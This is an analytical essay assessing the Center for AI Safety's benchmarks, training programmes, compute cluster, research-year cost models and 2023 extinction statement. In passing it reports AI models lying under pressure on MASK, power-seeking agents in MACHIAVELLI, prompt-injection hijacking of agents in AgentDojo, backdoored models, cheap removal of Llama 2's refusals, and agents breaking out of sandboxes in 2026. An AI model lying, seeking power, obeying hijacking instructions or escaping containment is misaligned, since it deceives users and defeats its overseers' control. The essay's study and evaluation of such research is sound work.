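A safety benchmark can measure something distinct from capability and still provide little information about harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only risks their designers had already specified. They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, as HarmBench does. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

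Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how common those requests are. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the refusal rate was 97.8% on self-harm and 84.8% on sexual content. About 0.05% of real conversations in their data involved self-harm, and 5.9% involved sexual content. The estimated rate of unwanted answers is therefore 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000, for self-harm, and 0.152 × 0.059, or about 1 in 110, for sexual content. (They print about 1 in 830 for the latter, which does not match their own inputs.)

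Adjusting for frequency alone would mislead anyone worried about catastrophe, because requests for help with a pandemic weapon are extremely rare and would rank near the bottom. Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to account for severity, which matters more for the Center's purposes.

### The Center's own tests

Some of Hendrycks's earlier benchmarks fail as safety tests by the standard of the *Safetywashing* study. ETHICS, on which he was the lead author, has one of the highest correlations with general capabilities. ImageNet-A, his collection of photographs that confuse image classifiers, also has one of the highest, at 97.9%.

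WMDP is unusual because its scores have a strong negative correlation with general capability. It measures a dangerous capability, and models that have more of it score lower. Making a model more capable therefore lowers its score, which makes WMDP hard to use for safetywashing.

**MACHIAVELLI**, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2023, measures an AI agent's conduct in text adventure games. The agent earns points for achievements, while the scoring program counts its harmful acts and gains in power. A player choosing at random would score 100 for harm and for power. Agents trained only to collect points tended to behave worse, and telling a language model to act morally reduced the harm but also lowered its points somewhat. Zou and colleagues later trained a Llama 2 model in these games to suppress power-seeking. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did somewhat worse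 on conduct, but that scores differed little between models, which gives researchers little to compete over.

**MASK** measures lying, which TruthfulQA cannot distinguish from error. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that rewards a false answer. A model lies if, for example, it says under neutral questioning that a company was fined, then denies it while acting as the company's spokesman. If the model had wrongly believed all along that there was no fine, the denial would be an error, and the model would still count as honest.

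MASK has more than 1,500 examples. The situations include inventing statistics, defending an earlier falsehood and continuing a draft that contains one, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In the first tests, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, about 63% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, giving honest answers in just under half of cases.

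MASK is the clearest measure of safety among the Center's tests, and it has begun to steer research as intended. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, for example, tries to improve models' scores on it. xAI's 2025 framework requires a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a very lenient limit. In November 2025, xAI reported rates of 46% and 49% for two versions of Grok 4.1, up from 43% for Grok 4.

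**Humanity's Last Exam** (2025) measures capability in subjects from classics to mathematics. Time reported that models had begun to get top marks on many popular tests, so researchers needed harder ones. The Center and Scale AI collected questions from experts around the world, and more than 1,200 people had contributed by the end of 2024. At the exam's release in January 2025, the best models scored under 10%. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

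The Center justifies the exam by arguing that governments and the public cannot oversee systems whose abilities they do not know. But the exam also gives developers a prestigious target, so under the Center's externality rule it has the same weakness as MMLU. The best reason to count it as safety work is a less famous result, that the first models tested were badly overconfident and often claimed to be nearly certain of wrong answers. *Safetywashing* found that this kind of calibration error was one of the properties that did not simply improve with capability.

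### Paying other people to build tests

The Center has also tried to get outsiders to build benchmarks. *Race to the Top*, an essay arguing that safety benchmarks could steer competition toward safety, mentions an early offer of up to $500,000 for ideas.

The competition that eventually ran, SafeBench, offered $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, for finished benchmarks. It opened in March 2024 and closed in February 2025, with categories for robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. SafeBench drew nearly 100 submissions, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

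Three entries won first prizes:

- **Cybench** has agents attempt tasks from professional hacking competitions. Stanford Law School describes it as a collaboration between two Stanford research centers.
- **AgentDojo**, by Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, tests whether an agent can do useful work while attackers try to hijack it, for example with instructions hidden in an email.
- **BackdoorLLM** tests attacks that plant trojans in language models, and defenses against them.

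The five second prizes went to CVE-Bench (exploiting real software flaws), BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols), JailBreakV (jailbreaks on models that read images), Poser (catching models that fake good behavior) and a test of what models know about themselves and their situation. Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench measure dangerous abilities, so stronger models will generally do better on them. Like WMDP, they can help people spot a hazard, but a rising score means that models are becoming more capable of harm.

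Cybench and AgentDojo both came out in 2024, while the competition was open, and had users before the winners were announced in April 2025. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes used Cybench to test models before their release, and Anthropic has reported scores on it. The prizes may have encouraged the work, but they probably did little to get the benchmarks adopted.

The US institute's results on AgentDojo are also relevant to whether a benchmark should stay fixed. In January 2025 it reported that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Its testers then designed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

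## Courses, the compute cluster and what they produced

The Center's courses were for people who, unlike entrants in a benchmark competition, did not already know how to build a benchmark. Its fellowships and workshops brought in philosophers, lawyers and others from outside machine learning. It also set up a computing cluster for researchers who had projects but lacked the computing power to run them. The Center has published many figures on attendance and papers, but very few on what participants did afterward.

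### The machine-learning course

Hendrycks spent about eight months preparing Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course that the Center released in 2022. Richard Ngo's course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, had already taught hundreds of people the main ideas and arguments. But according to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, nobody offered a course on experimental safety research with the lectures and assignments that a university would expect. Most existing material also assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center did not want to assume that of machine-learning researchers.

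| Section | Subjects | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Motivation, review of deep learning | Written and programming |
| Hazard analysis | Hazard, exposure and vulnerability; how accidents happen; extreme events | Written |
| Robustness | Deliberate attacks, unprecedented events | Written; programming methods for resisting attacks |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection, uncertainty, transparency, trojans, unplanned behavior | Written; programming on anomalies and on trojans |
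| Alignment | Honesty, avoiding power, machine ethics | Written; finding inconsistencies in models trained on ethics |
| Systemic safety | AI for better decisions, for computer defense and for cooperation | None listed |
| Existential risk | Main arguments, specific hazards, capabilities externalities | Final reflection |

The introductory lecture mentions existential hazards, but the course makes the full case only at the end, after students have spent weeks on problems that make sense without it. In the final assignment, students judge the arguments for themselves.

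The course launched without a lecture on avoiding power because there was so little experimental research to teach, though Hendrycks and Woodside had given the problem the highest rating for both importance and neglectedness. Monitoring, which had ready-made datasets, got five lectures and two programming assignments. A course built from existing experiments will tend to steer students toward problems that researchers have already studied experimentally.

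### The summer scholars

The Center tried the course on undergraduates in the summer of 2022. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* advertised nine paid weeks of machine learning training, meant to prepare students for safety research. More than 450 people applied, and the Center admitted just over 100. It asked them to commit 30 to 40 hours a week and paid up to $4,500 to those who finished, with money from FTX's charitable fund.

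Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, reported its results in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out. Many of the dropouts had thought the 30 to 40 hours stated in the application was an exaggeration. Women's odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times men's, though this is a rough estimate from a small group. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two students appeared to have enrolled only for the money.

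Forty-four of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said it had made them think it was less important. All 63 answered the survey because the Center withheld their final payment until they did. Nobody surveyed the dropouts in the same way, so the figures describe only the 60% of students who finished, the ones the program suited best.

Woodside also reported that the machine-learning material crowded out the safety material, which got about two weeks instead of the planned three.

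The Center had advertised on online forums and through groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously. All but a few of the students it admitted had a background in the movement. The program therefore taught technical skills to people who were sympathetic to AI safety, while the Center's main plan was to interest people who already had those skills. Both approaches can produce safety researchers, but training an undergraduate takes much longer.

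The Center planned to survey the graduates the following spring on what they were doing, and Woodside wrote that this would be the real test. The Center's annual reviews for 2023 and 2024 include no results from the survey.

### Shorter courses, then a broader one

The Center did not repeat the summer program, but that autumn it ran a shorter version for people who already knew deep learning. According to *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, the course took about five hours a week for eight weeks, with one track for newcomers to AI safety and another for people who already knew the arguments. Participants watched recorded lectures, did homework and met weekly for discussion. Those who could legally work in the United States received $1,000 on completion.

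The stipend had fallen to $500 by the spring 2023 course, according to *Skill up in ML for AI safety*. For 40 hours of work, that came to about $12.50 an hour, close to the roughly $14 that the summer scholars had earned for about eight times as many hours. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* lists a higher expected workload for the next course, between five and ten hours a week. Two online groups in 2023 together brought in about 100 students, researchers and engineers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), which does not report how many finished.

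The Center offered $2,000 research scholarships, which its *CAIS Field Building* describes as open to undergraduates and master's students who had found someone to supervise a safety project.

In December 2024, Taylor & Francis published Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. It draws on safety engineering, economics and philosophy, and readers do not need to know machine learning. Hendrycks organizes the book's material on catastrophe around the Center's four sources of risk, so students learn this as the standard division. A free online course based on the book had 240 participants at its launch.

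By November 2026 the Center was advertising the course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders," and it had added an introductory course on Coursera. The Center's homepage, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, gives no completion rate and doesn't report where earlier participants went. The book and its course will probably produce fewer machine-learning researchers per student than the 2022 course did, but they could do more for lawyers and officials, whom the Center needed more as it moved toward policy.

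### Philosophers, lawyers and conference evenings

In 2023 the Center paid a dozen academic philosophers to work on AI safety for seven months. They wrote 21 papers on topics such as power-seeking and the moral status of AI systems. They also started two books, three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, and a journal special issue that received more than 30 papers.

This is the best-documented result of any of the Center's fellowships and courses. It was also fairly expensive. Only part of the $1,433,000 grant that Good Ventures lists went to the fellowship, so it cost at most about $119,000 per fellow and $68,000 per paper. Philosophers write papers anyway, so the gain is the difference between these 21 papers and what the fellows would have written instead. The journal issue and the workshops are better signs of a lasting effect, because they drew work from people the Center had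 not paid. The Center has since started a three-month AI and Society Fellowship on how institutions and policy could respond to advanced AI.

Twenty legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers attended a three-day workshop on law and AI safety in 2023, and some of them later founded a consortium of legal academics. A workshop on controlling AI chips in August 2024 also had 20 participants, including 14 professors who specialized in the security of computing hardware.

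At machine-learning conferences, the Center held workshops, where researchers present papers to a smaller audience, and socials, which are informal evening gatherings. It ran a safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 and gave prizes to authors who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers. A workshop on AI agents at NeurIPS in 2024 received 51 submissions and accepted 34. About 300 people came to each of two socials in 2023, and more than 200 in total came to two in 2024. Most people at these events were presumably going to the conference anyway, so the events were cheap to run, but it is hard to tell whether they changed anybody's work.

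The Center also says that it helped start and advised on a $20 million fund for AI safety research at the US National Science Foundation. That is enough for about 40 of the foundation's typical computer-science grants, each paying for most of one doctorate. If the Center's help was decisive, it may have added more researchers this way than through all of its courses, but the claim is its own and includes no details of what it contributed.

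### Why academics needed a cluster

Modern AI research runs on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. A language model's parameters must fit in these chips' memory for the model to run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and one with 70 billion takes up 140. The Center's original processors, Nvidia A100s, hold 80 gigabytes each, so the larger model needs at least two just to load. Training takes several times more memory than loading, and a typical paper requires dozens or hundreds of runs.

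University laboratories can rarely afford a compute cluster like this one, and researchers at companies that can may not be free to publish attacks on their employer's products.

The Center launched the cluster in February 2023. According to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs, and the application form was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. Professors bring groups of students, so this also let the Center reach many researchers with few decisions. Nine of the 16 professors it named as users were assistant professors, who are early in their careers and likely to supervise many more students.

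By November 2023 about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024 the totals were about 350 researchers, 109 papers and more than 4,000 citations. Seventy-seven of the papers came from 2024.

If all 256 processors had run without a break that year, they would have supplied about 2.2 million processor-hours, or 29,000 for each of the 77 papers. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $44,000 of computing per paper, less than half of what a doctoral student costs for a year. The Center paid none of the authors' salaries, so the cluster looks like good value if the papers would not otherwise have existed.

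### How access narrowed

The Center later closed general applications to the cluster. In 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for the SafeBench prizes. The Center no longer had to judge proposals, but new outside access was limited to safety researchers who already had some funding. Professors who were curious about the field but had no funding for it, the people the original plan was meant to win over, could no longer get in this way.

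The cluster has also shrunk, to 80 A100s by 2026. Running all year, these supply about 700,000 processor-hours (80 × 8,760), or roughly 4,700 for each of about 150 users. That is the same as a little over half a processor running continuously, with which a user could do a good deal of work on a 7-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two processors, so the same share would run one for just over three months.

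In practice most users are idle at any given time, so an active project can use much more than half a processor. Academics still can't train models like those of the leading companies on the cluster, but they can use it to test, attack and modify models that someone else has trained.

### What kinds of papers it supported

Much of the work was on attacks and hidden behavior. One group found it could cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1% for a few hundred dollars, a result that came up in a US Senate forum on AI. Others studied trojans and unlearning. Another paper described a simple lie detector, which asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers.

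These are close to the Center's agenda, though many of the professors had probably already studied attacks and trojans. That fits the worry that researchers would keep their old topics and gain a new source of support.

A few papers are harder to classify as safety. *The Reversal Curse* showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. This is a valuable finding about how language models learn, but its obvious use is to build models that reason better. Another project assembled a much larger dataset of software with security flaws, which could help train programs that find such flaws for defenders or attackers. Under the Center's rule against capabilities externalities, the researchers would at least have to consider such uses.

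The citation total averages 37 per paper, but a few papers receive most of the citations in machine learning, and the cluster's list includes some of the Center's own prominent work, such as MACHIAVELLI and the automated jailbreaking method that made headlines in 2023. The Center did not publish a separate count for outside users.

### Pricing a year of research

In 2023 the Center published models that compared its programs by cost. The unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as robustness to deliberate attacks. The expected number for each participant is:

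QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ (*h* × *r* × *p* × *d* × *k*) d*t*, over 60 years

- *s* is the value of the person's job compared with a research scientist's. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1.
- *a* is ability compared with the average researcher.
- *h* is the share of working time that goes to research.
- *r* is the relevance of the topic. Trojans count as 10, reducing power-seeking as 100, and unrelated work as 0.
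- *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak.
- *d* discounts later work by 20% a year.
- *k* is the chance that the person is still working in AI.

The benefit of a program is the total with it minus the total without it.

The analysts began with a simple case in which a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would work on robustness for the next 58 years with the program and on something irrelevant without it. Before the discount and other adjustments, the program produces 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, QARYs per student, which comes to 11.6 for all ten and 58 per million dollars.

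With the 20% annual discount, work done *t* years from now counts for 0.8ᵗ, so the 58 years of research are worth about 2.9 years of research today. The whole program's value falls to 0.57 QARYs, or 2.9 per million dollars.

The estimates for real programs were as follows. Atlas was an outside fellowship for high school students, and the student group represents the kind found at a few top universities. The last two rows are imaginary grants included for comparison. They assume a researcher ten times as able as average who switches from irrelevant work to trojans.

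| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Student scholarships | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop, 2022 | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
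| Fund a top scientist for 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Fund a top doctoral student for 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The analysts rated the summer scholars program below paying for one very good doctoral student. The Center had already replaced it with the shorter course, which the analysts expected to do better. They also estimated that the NeurIPS workshop would still have produced about 250 of its 360 QARYs with $75,000 less in prize money.

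### One evening, 150 research years

The figure for the social is the one that most needs explaining, and it can be roughly rebuilt from the published inputs. The analysts expected about 300 people to attend. The average attendee counted as about 2.2 scientists, mostly because professors count for so much. The evening was supposed to raise the relevance of each person's later research by about 0.05. A career that starts now, with the 20% discount, is worth about 4.5 years of present work:

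300 × 2.2 × 0.05 × 4.5 ≈ 150

Everything here is fairly easy to defend except the 0.05. It is equivalent to assuming that one attendee in 200, or one or two of the 300, moves permanently from irrelevant work to trojan research because of the evening. The analysts counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee.

That assumption could be ten times too high or too low without anyone noticing. At 0.005 the social would gain 15 QARYs, and at zero it would gain nothing. But it cost so little that it would still match the grant to a top scientist if about one such evening in a hundred changed one person's career. I find that believable, so the social was a sensible thing to pay for, but the figure of 29,000 is a poor guide to how good it was. The Center also could not have spent a million dollars this way, because there are only a few large conferences a year.

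The analysts got the 0.05 by asking people with direct experience of the events what participants worked on before and after. They said that most of the other inputs were also quick guesses, which they had adjusted for consistency. When readers questioned the numbers, the Center replied that the comparisons between events did not depend much on them, because the assumed changes in relevance differed only by a factor of about two while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. One reader answered that the factor of two was itself an assumption.

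The analysts also considered an imaginary prize competition much like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with a slightly smaller budget and power-seeking as its subject. It scored 9,900 per million dollars, 25 times the real competition's score, mainly because they had assigned power-seeking ten times the relevance of trojans. Someone who thinks trojans matter more than power-seeking would get the opposite ranking.

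The discount rate mainly affects the choice between students and established researchers. At 20% a year, research done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate, counts for 17% as much as the same research done today. The analysts justified the rate by how new subfields grow, since one more researcher matters far more in a field of three than in a field of 300. People who expect dangerous AI soon would use an even higher rate. But someone who thinks the most useful safety work requires more advanced models might prefer later research, and so value the student programs much more.

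The models gave no value to people who do not do research, such as lobbyists and politicians, so they could help the Center choose between a workshop and a scholarship, but not between field-building and the advocacy it later expanded.

### What would have happened anyway

In a 2023 survey, 70% of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the Center's cluster, and the other 30% said the cluster had sped up their work considerably. This is the most direct evidence that any of the programs made a difference. But the Center for AI Safety did not report how many laboratories did not respond, and users of a free service have a reason to praise it. Some projects might also have gone ahead without the cluster by using smaller models.

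Most graduates of the summer program said they would not have taken part without the stipend, which suggests the money mattered to attendance. Their answers are weak evidence of how the program affected their careers, since people already drawn to AI safety might have entered the field another way, and the same lectures were free online.

No independent evaluation of the courses or the cluster appears to be public. The closest thing is the discussion of the cost models, whose code the Center published so that others could check it. One reader found that a calculation for the social divided by 400 attendees, although the model's own average was about 312. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the 0.05 figure.

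The analysts recommended comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of similar people who had not taken part. The summer program was unusually well suited to this because the Center turned away about 350 applicants. It could have tracked the research of the 100 who came closest to admission alongside that of the 100 or so it accepted.

Even that might have been inconclusive. If 20% of the admitted students and 10% of the rejected ones ended up in safety research, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 5, making it barely distinguishable from chance. A smaller effect would be undetectable, although it could still be worth $330,000. The cluster would be easier to study, because its users publish within a year or two. The Center could compare their papers with those of any applicants it had no room for.

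## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The Center's courses and computing cluster reached a few hundred researchers at a time. On May 30, 2023, the Center tried to reach the whole field at once with a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The idea of a single-sentence statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought more people could agree to one sentence than to a letter. Hendrycks also wanted to keep it short, telling the New York Times that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list dilutes the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

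A simple calculation supports his point. If each potential signer had a 95% chance of accepting any one proposal, independently of the others, only about 21% would accept all thirty (0.95³⁰). In practice, someone who accepts one proposal is more likely to accept the others, so the true share would be higher, but each added proposal would still lose some signers.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but executives of the major AI companies did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, declined to sign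 because he thought the letter asked for too little, but he signed the Center's statement, as Worley (2023) pointed out in *Statement on AI Risk*.

### Who signed and who did not

The Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The sentence then circulated inside the leading AI companies, where some employees signed it. Roose counted more than 350 signatories from the AI field on the day of release.

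The Center checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This prevented fake signatures but was slow. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on LessWrong, one supporter complained that new names were not appearing. He added that most academics would never work with Hinton and would find it more useful to know who at their own university had signed. An organizer replied that a team was verifying names as quickly as it could.

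The best-known signatories were Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did Bill Gates, professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a US congressman. Other signatories included the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that accounts of AI catastrophe neglect slow harms, and Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money has supported the Center.

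Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. LeCun had called such warnings "AI doomism." The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus had not signed either, although he had just urged the US Senate to regulate AI. Musk did not sign, and the Center's supporters did not know whether anyone had asked him.

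### Making private worry public

The Center for AI Safety explained in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

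Suppose 30 of a university's 100 AI researchers worry about extinction, and each will speak up only if at least ten colleagues seem to agree. If each guesses that only three colleagues agree, all 30 stay silent, and their silence makes the guess look right. A public list of 12 of their names would make all 30 willing to speak, even though nobody's opinion about AI had changed.

Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament something similar. He said that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. If he and Hendrycks were right, anonymous surveys from before the statement should show a good deal of concern, and concern would not necessarily have risen afterward.

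### Surveys before and after

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared several rounds of a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The 2022 round came before the statement and the 2023 round a few months after it. Respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task, then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)."

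| Round | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Average chance | Share giving it at least 10% | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | n/a | n/a | 49% |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 68% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 70% |

Survey evidence supports the first prediction well. Nearly half of the 2022 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction. In another survey that year, 36% of language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of that survey's target population took part, so it may overstate the concern, but there were clearly more worried researchers than the "handful of doomers" that Hendrycks said people imagined.

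The statement did not make the average researcher more worried. The share giving at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome fell by ten points, far more than sampling error would explain (the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points), though a different mix of respondents might account for some of the drop. The share fell even though researchers now expected human-level machines 13 years sooner. Most of the growth in support for safety research came before 2022.

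Anonymous surveys cannot show whether people felt freer to speak, and other answers from 2023 suggest that the statement had a limited effect. About 55% of researchers still attributed concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research, compared with 59% the year before. A majority (54%) rated the problem of AI systems doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, as very important or among the most important in the field. But most did not think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems, which matters more for the Center's recruitment.

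The percentages are rough. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5%, and an average of 16.2%, for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of at least 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by people losing control of AI, even though that cannot be more likely than the outcome from all causes. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defends it in its *FAQ* by pointing out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But all four asked for percentages. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about extinction by 2100, the median was 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X."

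Survey results also depend on who answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the researcher survey. The signatories also chose to take part, so the number of names doesn't show what share of the field agrees with them.

AI Impacts has since surveyed 1,580 researchers for its 2024 round, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, even two years after the statement made the subject respectable.

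### What followed, and what the statement caused

The statement prompted wide press coverage that day, from the BBC to Fox News. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded by sharing it and writing that his government was "looking very carefully at this."

Other effects the Center suggested are doubtful. A week later, its newsletter described a rapid change of attitude at the White House, citing a new federal research plan that mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence. But the White House had published that plan on May 23, a week before the statement. The newsletter also quoted Sunak on a meeting, held before the statement, at which he had urged AI companies to adopt guardrails.

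The statement followed a rapid series of events. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the pause letter followed within days, and in May Hinton left Google and Altman asked the Senate for regulation. Public concern also predated the statement, as the Center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In June, Britain announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November. The statement may have contributed to this decision, but British officials were already talking to the companies. Six months after the summit, 25 leading AI scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that governments were still doing too little, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

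Public concern has produced little political pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between the scenario and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in promoting a different approach. Their finding is only weak evidence against the statement, because the Center aimed it mainly at experts and officials.

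### Whether it was marketing

Some critics thought the company heads were advertising. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had written that for someone like Altman, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy." The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark that warning about a distant threat costs a company far less than fixing the bias, errors and surveillance its products already cause. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies welcome rules that would burden smaller rivals more.

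Altman's conduct gave them some grounds. He supported government licenses for the makers of the largest models, but threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe when the European Union drafted rules that would bind the company. He then partly withdrew the threat. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported the two positions together.

The Center's supporters replied that most signatories were academics with no company to promote. That answers the charge about regulation, but Calo pointed out that AI scientists also gain when the public believes their field could end the world, because it makes their work look important. Hinton, however, had given up a position at Google to speak about the risk.

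The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz asked who was funding the Center, which did not immediately answer the same question from the Los Angeles Times. The Center's known early funding did not come from the companies whose heads signed the statement, though one of its main donors, FTX, had also invested heavily in Anthropic. The Center would have done better to volunteer this information in 2023. A warning can be both useful to a company and true, so the signatories' motives are weak evidence about the risk.

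### Whether it distracted from present harms

Calo made the most careful version of this complaint, arguing that people can in principle care about both kinds of harm, but money and attention are finite, and the signatories had themselves used the word "priority." The Center usually replied that society can deal with both at once, and it also argued that the two camps often want the same remedies. Its newsletter endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group focused on present harms, that developers should be legally liable for damage and that people should be able to override an AI system's decisions.

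Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint. In three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more broadly that concern about one danger from AI usually accompanies concern about the others.

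The researchers who answered the 2023 survey also seem concerned about present harms. When asked about eleven possible scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario, and 71% said the same about AI worsening economic inequality.

These results make the distraction argument unlikely as a claim about public opinion, but they don't refute Calo's point about institutions. People reading headlines can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. Testing Calo's point would require tracking how committees and grantmakers spent their time and money before and after 2023.

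### Whether extinction belongs beside pandemics

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher, an AI educator and a computer scientist, objected to the ranking. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In 2023 a pandemic was ongoing and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, whereas they thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They added that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centers, and if not, other risks from AI should come first.

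Many people fall between the two. Like the Center, they think safeguards will take so long to develop that the work is urgent even if the danger is ten or twenty years away.

In *Existential Risk?*, the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI would lead to extinction at all, and that he would talk to people who could. Calo likewise saw "no obvious path" from chatbots to a system that could evade every attempt to contain it. Since then, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026. They did not escape all control or come close to endangering humanity, but escape from containment is no longer only speculative.

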